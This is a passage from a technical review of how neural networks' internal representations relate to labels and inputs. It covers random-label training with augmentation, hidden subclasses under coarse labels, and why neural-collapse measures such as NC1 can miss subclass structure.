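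They tested the first step by making a fixed number of altered copies of each image and giving every copy its own random label. The labels became harder to fit as the number of copies grew, and eventually the network could not fit them in 5,000 epochs. Then they gave all copies of an image the same random label. As the number of copies grew, nearest-neighbour accuracy on the real classes rose above that of the untrained network and levelled off.

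The time course fits this account. Neither the training loss nor the probe accuracy improved for about 3,000 epochs (nearly 600,000 updates), and then both improved rapidly. If the network had been able to memorise the crops one by one, the loss should have fallen before the probe accuracy rose.

To check whether the network had learned to treat crops of one image alike, they divided the average distance between two altered copies of an image by the average distance between different images. A ratio near 1 means two crops of one cat photograph are about as far apart as two unrelated photographs. The ratio was 0.87 before training and 0.99 after training on random labels without augmentation. With augmentation, it fell to 0.68 for random labels and 0.69 for true ones. The embeddings from true labels still gave accuracy 15 points higher, so insensitivity to the alterations, at least as measured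 by this average, can't account for everything the network learns from true labels.

Anagnostidis and colleagues also used mixup, which blends two images. Unlike a crop, a blend doesn't keep the original label. Mixup fits the capacity argument because 50,000 images form about 1.25 billion pairs, and each pair can be blended in a continuous range of proportions. Becker and colleagues found that mixup made random labels harder, though not impossible, to read from networks trained on true labels, which supports the idea that it discourages memorising single images. But the 76.2% comes from all the alterations together, so it's unclear how much mixup contributed.

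The argument remains a hypothesis about why the features improve. The network can't memorise every crop because the crops exceed its capacity, but this doesn't explain why treating crops of the same image alike should also give different cats similar representations.

### One label per image

A network can learn from augmentation without any shared labels. In *Discriminative Unsupervised Feature Learning with Exemplar Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dosovitskiy, Fischer and colleagues (2014) cut small patches from unlabelled photographs and made each patch its own class. They filled each class with copies of its patch that were shifted, rescaled, rotated by up to 20 degrees and changed in contrast and colour. Their larger networks learned to distinguish 16,000 of these classes, each with 100 copies. A linear classifier trained on the resulting features outperformed earlier unsupervised methods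 on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10.

Anagnostidis and colleagues relate this to their own task by splitting the loss in two. With a squared-error loss, $n$ images and $B$ alterations $T_1,\dots,T_B$, the loss of a network $f$ equals

$$\frac{1}{2nB^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a,b=1}^{B}\|f(T_ax_i)-f(T_bx_i)\|^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl\|y_i-\frac1B\sum_{a=1}^{B}f(T_ax_i)\Bigr\|^2 .$$

The first term measures how much the network's output varies across altered copies of the same image, and contains no labels. The second pulls the average output for each image towards that image's label $y_i$. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had derived a similar split for cross-entropy.

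With ten random labels, the second term pulls a cat and a truck towards the same output whenever they share a label. With one label per image, it pushes all images apart equally. Anagnostidis and colleagues varied the number of random labels between these extremes and found that more labels gave higher nearest-neighbour accuracy. All these labellings are equally uninformative about what the images show, so the result supports the view that the damage comes from forcing unrelated images together.

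But both terms apply to the network's output, and both are zero once the network fits every altered copy perfectly, regardless of the embedding. So the split describes what training rewards, but it doesn't prove that the encoder, rather than the projector, will learn to ignore the alterations.

### Is augmentation a form of supervision?

People choose alterations that they know leave the object recognisable, such as mirroring a picture of a cat. One can therefore object that the network had more information than the random labels, and that the useful features reflect the designer's knowledge as much as the images.

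Dosovitskiy and colleagues concede part of this, pointing out that a network that learns to ignore colour changes can't be expected to do well at telling black panthers from pumas. In that case augmentation removes a real regularity from the representation because the designer treated it as irrelevant. The earlier *Unsupervised feature learning by augmenting single images* (2013) defends the method on the grounds that most other unsupervised methods use similar expert knowledge. That is a fair defence against competing methods, but it doesn't help to establish that the features came from the images alone.

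A small artificial example from Anagnostidis and colleagues shows this dependence clearly. Each input has some coordinates that carry its class and others that contain only noise, and the alterations change only the noise. The network learns to ignore the noise, but the choice of alterations effectively determined which coordinates it would ignore. If the alterations had changed the class coordinates instead, the same training would have encouraged the network to ignore the classes.

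But augmentation doesn't act like a set of true labels either. In another experiment, Anagnostidis and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and, instead of altering each one, used 50 different photographs of the same true class. For a cat, these were photographs of other cats, all given the first cat's label. With true labels, this raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 36.8% to 82.7%. With random labels, accuracy rose only from 11.4% to 12.4%, whereas ordinary crops and colour changes of the same 1,000 images gave 54.7%.

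The replacement photographs contain far more information about the true classes than any crop does, but the network could not use it, probably because cats appeared under all ten random labels and nothing in the photographs showed which cats had the same label. Two crops of one photograph share textures and colours that the network can detect. Augmentation therefore links versions of a single image, but it gives the network no information that two different cats are alike.

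If photographs of different cats end up near each other, that must therefore come from resemblances between the photographs and from the network's architecture. Features learned on CIFAR-10 with random labels were also useful for classifying two other image datasets, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, so they are not specific to the training images.

The objection still matters for the dispute over labels and inputs, because the choice of augmentations contributed a great deal to the result. On those 1,000 images, random labels with ordinary augmentation gave better features than true labels without it (54.7% against 36.8%). Without augmentation, training on random labels left the embedding worse than an untrained one. Benign memorisation is therefore good evidence that layers before the last can learn input structure when the labels carry no information about it, but much weaker evidence that the input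 distribution alone decides which structure they learn.

A more direct test would hold the images and random labels fixed, change the kind of alteration, and probe for distinctions that each kind should remove. Anagnostidis and colleagues varied the strength of the alterations and found that stronger ones gave better features for CIFAR-10's ten classes, which people can still recognise after a crop or a colour change. Strong colour changes might give worse features for a dataset where colour helps separate the classes, such as one with panthers and pumas.

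## Do subclasses that share one label stay separate?

A network can fit coarse labels perfectly whether it merges the subclasses that share a label or keeps them separate. Collapse theory predicts that they merge, but in several experiments they stayed separate, at least for some networks and some classes.

### Hidden subclasses and uneven accuracy

The question matters in practice because a classifier can be accurate on average and still fail on a group of images that has no label of its own. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) trained a network to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. About half of the benign photographs contain a brightly coloured patch, which the labels do not record. In the network's last-layer representations, the benign photographs with a patch were still separate from those without one.

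Sohoni and colleagues connect this separation to differences in accuracy. A network's prediction depends only on the representation, so if the representations of two subclasses had the same distribution, the network would be right equally often on both. To put a number on this, let $p$ and $q$ be the distributions of representations for two subclasses of one class, and let $R$ be the region that the classifier assigns to that class. The two accuracies are $p(R)$ and $q(R)$, and

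$$|p(R)-q(R)|\;\le\;\sup_B|p(B)-q(B)|,$$

where $B$ ranges over all regions. The right-hand side is 0 if the two distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. An accuracy gap of 30 percentage points therefore requires a value of at least 0.3.

To find subclasses without subclass labels, they reduced each class's representations to a few dimensions with UMAP (a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together) and then clustered them, choosing the number of clusters automatically. The table gives precision and recall for the cluster that best matched each known subclass. Precision is the share of the cluster's images that belong to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass's images that fall in the cluster. At least 70% of repeated runs reached these values.

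| Labelled class | Hidden subclass | Share of class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 5 to 9 | The digit 8, made rare | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Water birds | Photographed on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Land birds | Photographed on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Benign lesions | No coloured patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Benign lesions | Needed a biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Blond faces | Men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |

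The clusters captured most of each subclass, but several also contained many other images. Only 14% of the faces in the best cluster for blond men were men, little more than twice their share of the class, so training on hair colour alone had separated men and women only loosely. Sohoni and colleagues got a much cleaner split of the same photographs when they clustered representations from another network, pre-trained on a massive image collection. The best cluster for blond men was then 93% blond men and contained 68% of all the blond men.

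Some clusters matched divisions that nobody had labelled. In 60% of the runs on digits, for example, the 7s split into two writing styles. Retraining a network to do well on its worst cluster raised accuracy on the worst subclass from 63.3% to 76.2% for the birds and from 40.3% to 53.7% for the faces.

These results do not test collapse. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, all subclasses have the same training accuracy, so the inequality above no longer implies any separation between them. Yang and colleagues looked for separation in such networks.

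### Five labels for ten classes

Coarse CIFAR-10 merges airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on these labels with every combination of three initial learning rates (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001) and three weight decays ($5\times10^{-3}$, $5\times10^{-4}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$). Six of the nine runs reached zero training error. Two runs with the lowest learning rate ended below 0.5%, and the run with the highest learning rate and strongest weight decay never reached a low error.

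The main results come from the run with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$. The researchers computed two standard measures of collapse, NC1 and NC2, for this network's five merged classes, and both behaved as in earlier studies. Even so, the small spread left within each merged class could separate its two original classes.

They then computed the table of average squared distances between the ten original classes. If $\mu_i$ is the mean representation of original class $i$ and $v_i$ is the total variance around it, the entry for classes $i$ and $j$ is

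$$D_{i,j}=\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2+v_i+v_j .$$

On the diagonal, $D_{i,i}=2v_i$. Subtracting the average of $D_{i,i}$ and $D_{j,j}$ from $D_{i,j}$ therefore leaves exactly the squared distance between the two class means.

Yang and colleagues drew the table as a heat map in which darker cells mean smaller distances. The diagonal shows distances within each original class. Two parallel lines, five cells away on either side, show distances between classes that share a label, such as airplanes and dogs. All three lines should be equally dark if labels determine the representations, but only the diagonal should be dark if the input data does.

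Yang and colleagues published heat maps from epochs 20, 120, 240 and 350. The diagonal darkened first, and the two outer lines followed. At the end all three were dark, but the diagonal was clearly the darkest. The labels had therefore brought airplanes and dogs much closer together without merging their means.

A network trained for 1,000 epochs still had this pattern, so the pattern does not disappear quickly once the network has fitted its labels, though it could still disappear slowly.

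### Recovering the original classes

The heat maps show class averages. To look at individual images, Yang and colleagues used t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. They plotted each merged class separately and coloured the points by original class. The two original classes formed well-separated clusters in each plot.

Such plots can mislead, because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods and not distances, and so can turn a slight separation into a wide gap. The researchers therefore added a test that returns to the full representations:

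1. Reduce the training representations to two dimensions with t-SNE.
2. Within each merged class, divide the points into two clusters with k-means, a method that assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres and adjusts the centres until they settle.
3. Use the resulting ten clusters as labels, and train a linear classifier to predict them from the original representations.
4. Apply this classifier to the CIFAR-10 test images, try every way of matching the clusters to the ten original classes, and report the highest accuracy.

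The accuracy was above 93%. A linear probe trained with the true ten labels did about equally well, and so did a ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes from the start.

The baseline for that number is the accuracy possible with a representation that contains only the coarse label. Even a perfect five-way classifier would have to guess between two original classes for every image, so it could not exceed 50%. In general, if the original classes are equally common, this limit is the number of merged classes divided by the number of original classes.

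The linear classifier also shows that the t-SNE clusters reflect a real difference in the representations, one that extends to images outside the training set. If t-SNE had split the airplanes and dogs arbitrarily, a classifier trained on the two halves would not have distinguished new airplanes from new dogs. Like any linear probe, the classifier does not measure how large the difference is.

The procedure uses some outside knowledge. Choosing the best matching between clusters and original classes requires little of it, because each merged class has only two clusters to assign to two classes, which makes 32 sensible matchings in all. Knowing that each label covers exactly two classes helps more. CIFAR-10 also suits k-means because its classes are equally large. Sohoni and colleagues found that k-means often missed small clusters in their own datasets, even well-separated ones. The reconstruction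 would probably be less accurate if the subclasses were unequal in size and their number were unknown.

The high accuracy also suggests that the network was trained with data augmentation, since Anagnostidis and colleagues' ResNet-18 scored well below 90% without it, even with true labels. Augmentation provides no information about which images are airplanes and which are dogs, but it can make the features of both more reliable, so it may have helped the two classes separate as cleanly as they did.

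### Twenty labels for ten classes

Yang and colleagues trained a network on Fine CIFAR-10, which splits each class at random into two labels, and tracked the distances between the twenty groups during training. Early on, the two halves of each class were close together, so the representations were converging towards ten clusters even though the network was training on twenty labels. Later the halves moved apart, as they had to for the network to fit the labels. At the end of training, the two halves of the cat class were still closer to each other than to groups from other classes, but the pattern was weaker than before.

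The fine-label result is in one respect stronger evidence than the coarse result against the view that labels alone determine representations. Subclasses under a coarse label can stay separate even when the class means form a perfect simplex ETF. With fine labels, however, the twenty class means were unequally spaced, so the inputs affected the arrangement that NC2 describes as well as the spread within each class.

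Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect in three synthetic tasks modelled on next-word prediction. The inputs shared hidden attributes, but their labels were distinct and did not indicate which inputs had an attribute in common. The representations still grouped by shared attribute early in training, an effect the researchers call transient.

### When subclasses merge

People normally create coarse labels by grouping things that resemble each other, unlike airplanes and dogs. A network may be less likely to keep similar subclasses apart. CIFAR-100 can be used to test this because its 100 classes are officially grouped into 20 superclasses of five similar classes each.

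Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the official superclasses and found that it separated only some of the original classes. In one vehicle superclass, bicycles and motorcycles mixed but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Among the invertebrates, crabs and lobsters mixed, while the other three classes were more distinct. When they instead merged the hundred classes at random into 20 groups of five, the original classes separated much better. Merging the CIFAR-10 classes at random gave the same pattern of distances as merging them by remainder.

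A likely explanation is that the network learns whatever features it needs to tell one merged class from another. Airplanes and dogs have few features in common that frogs, ships and trucks lack, so the network needs some features for airplanes and others for dogs. When bicycles and motorcycles share a label, features that respond to both may be enough.

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) gives theoretical support for part of this explanation. It distinguishes features common to a coarse class from features specific to its subclasses. A network trained with coarse labels on only easy examples is virtually unable to learn the specific features with any realistic amount of data and time. This conflicts with the Coarse CIFAR-10 result only if airplanes and dogs share features that are enough to identify their label.

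However, the CIFAR-100 comparison lacks plots for a network trained on all hundred classes, which would show how much of the mixing comes from the shared label. Bicycles and motorcycles are harder to tell apart than airplanes and dogs under any labels, so some mixing might remain even in that network.

To control similarity directly, Yang and colleagues turned to artificial data. They drew inputs from eight Gaussian clusters of 500 points each, merged the clusters in pairs and trained a small two-layer network on the merged labels. They then divided the average squared distance between subclasses with the same label by the average squared distance within a subclass. If both subclasses have variance $v$, this ratio is

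$$1+\frac{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2}{2v},$$

so it is 1 when the two means coincide. For half of the pairs, the researchers placed the two cluster centres near each other and varied how near. The subclasses separated in the hidden layer only when their centres were far enough apart. The ratio also rose with the number of input dimensions and the width of the hidden layer, while weight decay made no difference.

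In this experiment, the inputs have a ratio above 1 before any training, so a ratio above 1 after training does not show that the network discovered the subclasses. If each coordinate of the two centres varies with variance $\tau^2$ around a shared point, and each coordinate of the noise has variance 1, the ratio in the raw inputs is about $1+\tau^2$. The experiment therefore tests whether training on coarse labels preserves a separation that is already clear in the inputs. Airplanes and dogs are much less clearly separated in raw pixels, so on CIFAR-10 the network must also have learned features that distinguish them.

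Separation depends on the network's architecture as well as on similarity. A DenseNet-121 trained on Coarse CIFAR-10 kept the original classes apart much as the ResNet-18 did, but a VGG-18 did not. The three lines in the VGG's distance table darkened at almost the same time and to nearly the same degree, as collapse theory predicts, and the two original classes under one label did not separate even early in training. Yang and colleagues do not identify the reason. The distance table would not show a separation much smaller than the spread within each class, so a linear probe might still find some difference between airplanes and dogs in the VGG network.

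The strength of the effect in the networks trained on CIFAR-10 also varied with the learning rate and weight decay. The images and labels were the same in all these runs, so even together they can't fully determine the representation. Architecture and training settings also influence how much of the input structure remains.

### Losses that bring subclasses together

Cross-entropy only requires that a linear classifier give the right scores, whereas a supervised contrastive loss compares the representations themselves. For an image $x$ with representation $f(x)$ of length one, the version in Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, is

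$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x^+\in P}\log\frac{e^{f(x)^\top f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)^\top f(x^+)/\tau}+\sum_{x^-\in N}e^{f(x)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}},$$

where $P$ contains the other images in the batch with the same label, $N$ contains those with different labels and $\tau$ here is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to similarity. The inner product of two vectors of length one is largest when they are identical, so the loss rewards every pair of images with the same label for having the same representation. With a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when each class collapses to a corner of a simplex ETF.

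To test whether this loses information about subclasses, Chen and colleagues trained networks on coarse labels and then fitted linear probes for the original classes. They also trained comparison networks with InfoNCE, a contrastive loss that uses no labels and brings together only altered copies of the same image. The table gives probe accuracies in percent. The third column shows the highest accuracy possible from the coarse label alone, by the rule given earlier. The last column is for a combined method that the researchers designed to keep subclasses apart.

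| Dataset | Merged and original classes | Coarse label alone | Supervised contrastive | InfoNCE | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 and 10 | 20 | 51.8 | 77.6 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 and 100 | 20 | 56.1 | 60.5 | 65.0 |
| MNIST | 2 and 10 | about 20 | 95.4 | 98.4 | 99.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67 and 200 | about 34 | 43.9 | 44.9 | 49.6 |

On CIFAR-10, training with two coarse labels, animal and vehicle, gave a representation that separated the ten classes far worse than training without labels did. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-100, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger number of coarse classes, since a network can collapse more easily when there are only two. But on both datasets, the networks trained with labels were more accurate than the coarse label alone would allow. On MNIST, a probe identified 95.4% of the digits from the representation of a network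 trained only to distinguish digits below 5 from the rest. The representations of new images therefore kept some subclass information, even under a loss function whose minimum is complete collapse.

The loss may not explain the whole gap between this 51.8% and the 93% that Yang and colleagues obtained using cross-entropy on the same images, because the groupings also differ. Chen and colleagues used two labels, animals and vehicles, which cover six and four original classes instead of two each, and animals share many features that vehicles lack. They also combined the contrastive losses with a cross-entropy loss, so the table does not isolate the effect of the contrastive part.

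Chen and colleagues' remedy has two parts because spreading out the representations is not enough to keep subclasses separate. A loss that rewards spread within each class stays the same if a sufficiently flexible network swaps the representations of an airplane and a dog that share a label. The two subclasses could therefore be thoroughly mixed when the loss is at its minimum. To place similar images near each other, they also use data augmentation and an autoencoder, which compresses each image and then reconstructs it. Removing the augmentation lowered accuracy by 35.4 points.

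The same reasoning applies to the unconstrained features model, in which images with the same label are interchangeable. If subclasses form clusters in a real network, the explanation must involve something that model leaves out, such as the architecture, data augmentation or the optimization path.

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, asked why subclasses merge on new images as well as on training images. They analysed a linear model in which each input is the sum of a class feature, a subclass feature, an irrelevant feature and noise. For example, the class might be dog or cat, the subclass fluffy or not fluffy, and the irrelevant feature grass or forest in the background. In this model, every solution that minimises the supervised contrastive loss gives all training inputs of a class the same representation.

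However, these solutions can behave in opposite ways on new inputs. When the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples, the weights can use the noise in each training input to cancel its subclass feature. A new input has different noise, so the cancellation fails and a linear classifier can recover the subclass almost perfectly. In the basic version of the model, where the subclass feature averages zero, the solution with the smallest weights ignores this feature, so no linear classifier can do better than guessing the subclass of a new input. Xue and colleagues conjecture that subclasses merge in practice because gradient descent tends towards such simple solutions.

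They also trained a ResNet-18 with a supervised contrastive loss on the official CIFAR-100 superclasses. A linear probe's accuracy on the 100 subclasses rose for about 200 epochs, reaching around 80% on some, and then fell to a low value. Accuracy on the superclasses did not fall. The network had learned to distinguish the subclasses without being trained on their labels, and then lost much of that ability.

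In a comparison of losses on CIFAR-100, subclass accuracy was 26.11% with the supervised contrastive loss, not far above the 20% that coarse labels alone allow. Giving an unsupervised contrastive loss a fifth of the total weight raised this to 41.37%. Chen and colleagues measured a much higher 56.1% with the same 20 superclasses. Part of the difference may be due to their additional cross-entropy loss or to the length of training, since subclass accuracy changed so much over time. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) says the precise mechanism is still not fully understood.

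### Related results from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have tested for subclass information using other data and kinds of training, but not the Coarse CIFAR-10 design. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) uses iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs classified by species, genus and family, to illustrate how a representation can retain information its task does not require.

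Sevetlidis distinguishes a sufficient representation, which contains everything needed for the best possible prediction, from a minimal one, which contains nothing more. A network predicting the coarse labels of Coarse CIFAR-10 could sort images into five groups, one per coarse label, or ten, one per subclass. Both representations are sufficient, but only the first is minimal. Collapse theory in effect predicts the minimal representation, but the ResNet-18 trained on this dataset learned a sufficient, non-minimal one. Sevetlidis also cautions that a probe can fail because it is too simple or has too few examples, so accuracy near the limit for coarse labels does not prove that the subclass information is gone.

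*BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model trained to match pictures of organisms with text giving their taxonomic names. After extensive training, the model's representations still contained differences between individuals of one species, in directions perpendicular to those that separate species. A classifier that uses only the directions between species would ignore these differences, so removing them would do little to reduce the training loss. But unlike one-hot labels, the text names also place related species near each other, so the result does not directly apply to ordinary classification.

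Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks on ImageNet with between 2 and 64 coarse classes. Networks with as few as eight classes matched human judgements of similarity among 1,854 kinds of object better than networks trained on the original thousand classes. This suggests that they kept distinctions finer than their eight labels, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers used the best-matching layer of each network, not necessarily the last. They also derived most of the coarse labels from another trained network's representations, so even eight labels contain information about which images that network treats as similar. When they derived the labels from raw pixels instead, the resulting networks matched activity in higher visual areas of the brain less well than an untrained network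 did.

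## Can the usual measures of collapse detect subclass structure?

In Yang and colleagues' ResNet-18, NC1 behaved as collapse theory predicts, yet airplanes and dogs with the same label stayed distinguishable. Both can be true because NC1 leaves out most directions in representation space and measures the size of the spread within a class, not its pattern.

### Which directions NC1 counts

The centred class means sum to zero, so $\Sigma_B$ has at most $K-1$ nonzero eigenvalues. Call them $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_R$, with unit eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_R$. The pseudo-inverse replaces each $\lambda_r$ by $1/\lambda_r$, which gives

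$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac1K\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)=\frac1K\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{u_r^\top\Sigma_W u_r}{\lambda_r}.$$

Each term divides the within-class variance along one direction by the between-class variance along the same direction. The sum does not include variance perpendicular to all the $u_r$. A ResNet-18 trained on Coarse CIFAR-10 has 512 features and five classes, so NC1 covers at most four directions and leaves out at least 508.

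An example in two dimensions shows how much this can hide. It is a calculation from the formula, not a published result. Suppose two classes have their means at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. Each class consists of two equally large subclasses, one 0.05 above the class mean and one 0.05 below it, with noise of standard deviation 0.005 along both axes. Then

$$\Sigma_B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_W=\begin{pmatrix}0.000025&0\\0&0.002525\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{NC1}=\tfrac12\times0.000025=0.0000125.$$

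By this measure the classes have almost completely collapsed. But the two subclasses of each class are 0.1 apart, which is 20 standard deviations, so the horizontal axis separates them almost without error. Raising the offset from 0.05 to 1 would not change NC1, even though the four subclasses would sit at the corners of a square and subclasses with the same label would be as far apart as the two class means. NC2 is zero at both offsets because changing the offset does not move the class means.

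The subclasses can also stay separate along a direction that affects NC1. If we rotate the offset to lie along the first axis, NC1 is still only about 0.0013. Shrinking the offset and the noise tenfold lowers NC1 a hundredfold, because variance scales with the square of length, but the subclasses remain 20 standard deviations apart. Repeating this makes NC1 as small as we like, so no positive value of NC1 rules out separable subclasses.

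Some papers use the name NC1 for a different quantity. *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?* (2024) and *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) define it as $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$, which includes spread in every direction. This is the trace ratio in the table. The last column gives Fisher's ratio for the two subclasses of one class, which is the squared distance between their means divided by the sum of their variances.

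| Arrangement of the subclasses | NC1 | Trace ratio | Fisher's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset up and down | 0.0000125 | 0.00255 | 100 |
| Offset along the first axis | 0.00126 | 0.00255 | 100 |
| Up and down, ten times smaller | 0.000000125 | 0.0000255 | 100 |
| First axis, ten times smaller | 0.0000126 | 0.0000255 | 100 |

### The size of the spread and its pattern

The trace ratio does reflect perpendicular spread, and would be about 1 for the square. But it cannot distinguish two tight subclasses from one broad cloud. If we replace each class in the first row with a single Gaussian cloud that has the same mean and covariance, the subclasses disappear, but $\Sigma_W$ and $\Sigma_B$ stay the same, as does every measure computed from them.

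This includes a measure that Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, proposed as a replacement for NC1. Their variability collapse index is

$$\mathrm{VCI}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T^{\dagger}\Sigma_B)}{\mathrm{rank}(\Sigma_B)},\qquad \Sigma_T=\Sigma_W+\Sigma_B,$$

and it is zero under full collapse. They derived it from the smallest squared error that a linear probe can reach when it predicts the class labels. It therefore tells us how easily a probe can read the labels we supply, and nothing about distinctions those labels leave out.

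NC1 can detect subclasses if we already know them and treat them as the classes. In the first arrangement, the four subclass means differ along both axes, and NC1 becomes

$$\frac14\left(\frac{0.000025}{1}+\frac{0.000025}{0.0025}\right)\approx0.0025.$$

Here a small NC1 does show that the subclasses form tight, separate groups, and NC1 hardly changes when the offset and noise shrink together. If we instead split one broad cloud at random into two halves, their means would differ only by chance and NC1 would be very large.

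Xu and Liu warn that the pseudo-inverse is numerically unstable, because rounding errors turn the zero eigenvalues of $\Sigma_B$ into small positive ones. Standard software therefore discards eigenvalues below a threshold, and the right threshold varies with the network and the dataset. A slight difference between subclasses also produces a small eigenvalue (0.0025 in this example, and 0.000025 after the tenfold shrinking), so a threshold meant to remove rounding errors could discard this eigenvalue too.

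### Measures that keep the scale and measures that ignore it

Yang and colleagues' table of average squared distances covers every direction and keeps the absolute scale. In the first arrangement, its entries would be 0.0001 within a subclass, 0.0101 between subclasses with the same label, and about 4 between classes. The subclasses can be distinguished from these numbers, but the first two values would look equally dark in a heat map with a linear colour scale from 0 to 4. In the ResNet-18 heat map, the diagonal was visibly darker than the other two lines, which suggests that the separation between subclasses was much larger in that network than in this example.

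Clustering, nearest-neighbour votes and information imbalance depend on which points are closer than others. If every distance within a class shrinks by the same factor, each image keeps its neighbours and its cluster. Like linear probes, these methods can therefore detect a tiny separation without showing that it is tiny. However, a penalty on a probe's weights can stop it from detecting a small separation, because if the distances shrink tenfold, the probe needs weights ten times as large.

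*The Sign Code* (2026) discards scale more drastically, keeping only whether each activation is positive or negative. It studies fully connected networks of many widths and depths trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Most of the networks were far from collapse, with more spread within classes than between them, but the signs were enough to recover the classes in networks that were wide and deep enough. These were the classes the networks had trained on, not hidden subclasses. Signs also depend on where zero lies. In the two-dimensional example, the sign of the second coordinate identifies the subclass if the subclasses are offset along the second axis, but both subclasses have the same signs if they are offset along the first.

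### Perpendicular variation in trained networks

Xu and Liu tracked two parts of the within-class spread while training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The part along the directions between class means fell steadily, but the part perpendicular to those directions kept growing.

They also proved that the training loss allows this if there are more features than classes and no penalty on the representations. Adding a large multiple of a vector $v$ with $Wv=0$ to the representation of one training example in each class changes no class scores and leaves $\Sigma_B$ unchanged, but makes the within-class spread as large as we like.

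The same construction works for subclasses. If we move every airplane by $+v$ and every dog by $-v$, and there are equally many of each, their shared class mean and all the scores stay the same. With 512 features and five coarse labels, the rows of $W$ and the differences between class means together span at most nine dimensions. Airplanes and dogs could therefore separate in at least 503 other dimensions without changing NC1 or the network's predictions.

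Whether a network appears to collapse can therefore depend on the measure. Xu and Liu trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under three settings. NC1 fell in all three, but the trace ratio showed no consistent trend towards collapse. On ImageNet, both measures fell. Xu and Liu attribute the difference to the number of features per class, which is about 51 for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and about 2 for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Perpendicular directions therefore make up a smaller part of the space on ImageNet. Hui and colleagues used the trace ratio in their study of collapse on new images, which may be one reason some of their training measurements stayed well above zero.

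More spread does not necessarily mean more information. In another experiment, Xu and Liu added a term to the loss that pushed images of the same class apart. With the term at its strongest, the trace ratio of a ResNet-50 rose from 1.6 to 10.0, and accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. But linear probes on ten other datasets did worse on average. On a dataset of car models, for example, accuracy fell from 60.1% to 43.6%.

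*BioCLIP 2* examines perpendicular variation with a known meaning, the differences between juveniles and adults and between males and females of the same species. As the training set grew from 1 million to 214 million images, species classifiers trained on one variant (such as juveniles) became better at identifying the species of the other (adults), and classifiers also became better at telling the two variants apart. Both can improve together if the difference between variants is perpendicular to the differences between species.

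To measure this, they put the differences between variants in the columns of a matrix $D$ and an orthonormal basis for the span of the species' mean representations in the columns of $U$. The ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\|U^\top D\|_F^2}{\|D\|_F^2}$$

is 0 if the variants differ only in perpendicular directions and 1 if they differ only in directions that the species means span. It fell as the training set grew. Meanwhile, Fisher's ratio between the variants rose, although the distance between their means shrank, because the variance around those means shrank even more. A measure of absolute distance would have suggested that the variants were merging, when they were in fact becoming easier to separate.

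Using an approximation near a species' prototype (the representation of its text label), the researchers derive that the loss is insensitive to perpendicular variation. But the derivation assumes that the model already assigns almost all the probability to the right species, and in that case small deviations in any direction barely raise the loss. The result also doesn't show that training will make the variants more separable, which the researchers say they have not proved.

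The argument about $K-1$ directions does not directly apply to this model either, because it has only 768 features and about 952,000 taxa, whose prototypes could together span the whole space. The measured separation is perpendicular to the differences among the tested species, but it may not be perpendicular to the differences among all taxa.

### NC1 on harder datasets

NC1 is often not close to zero on hard datasets, so the puzzle of how subclasses can survive when it is doesn't always arise. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, point out that in Papyan and colleagues' original measurements, the ratio of within-class to between-class variation was about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on a subset of ImageNet. They also consider the ratio of an image's typical distance from its class mean to the length of that mean. They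 measured 0.00075 on MNIST, while an earlier study had found about 0.33 on ImageNet.

They attribute the gap to the difficulty of the task and to the common practices of stopping training early and using data augmentation. Augmentation cannot explain the high value in the original measurements, because Papyan and colleagues trained without it.

Xu and Liu's results agree. They report an NC1 of 11.5 and a VCI of 0.72 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. Their formula for NC1 omits the division by $K$, which could inflate the 11.5. Even with that division, though, NC1 must be at least 2.5 for the VCI to be 0.72.

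NC1 leaves out perpendicular spread, so that spread does not explain these high values. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, similarly measured within-class variance only in the directions that the classifier uses. For networks trained from random weights on four image datasets, the normalised variance ranged from 0.26 on a dataset with 99% test accuracy to 2.33 on one with 34%.

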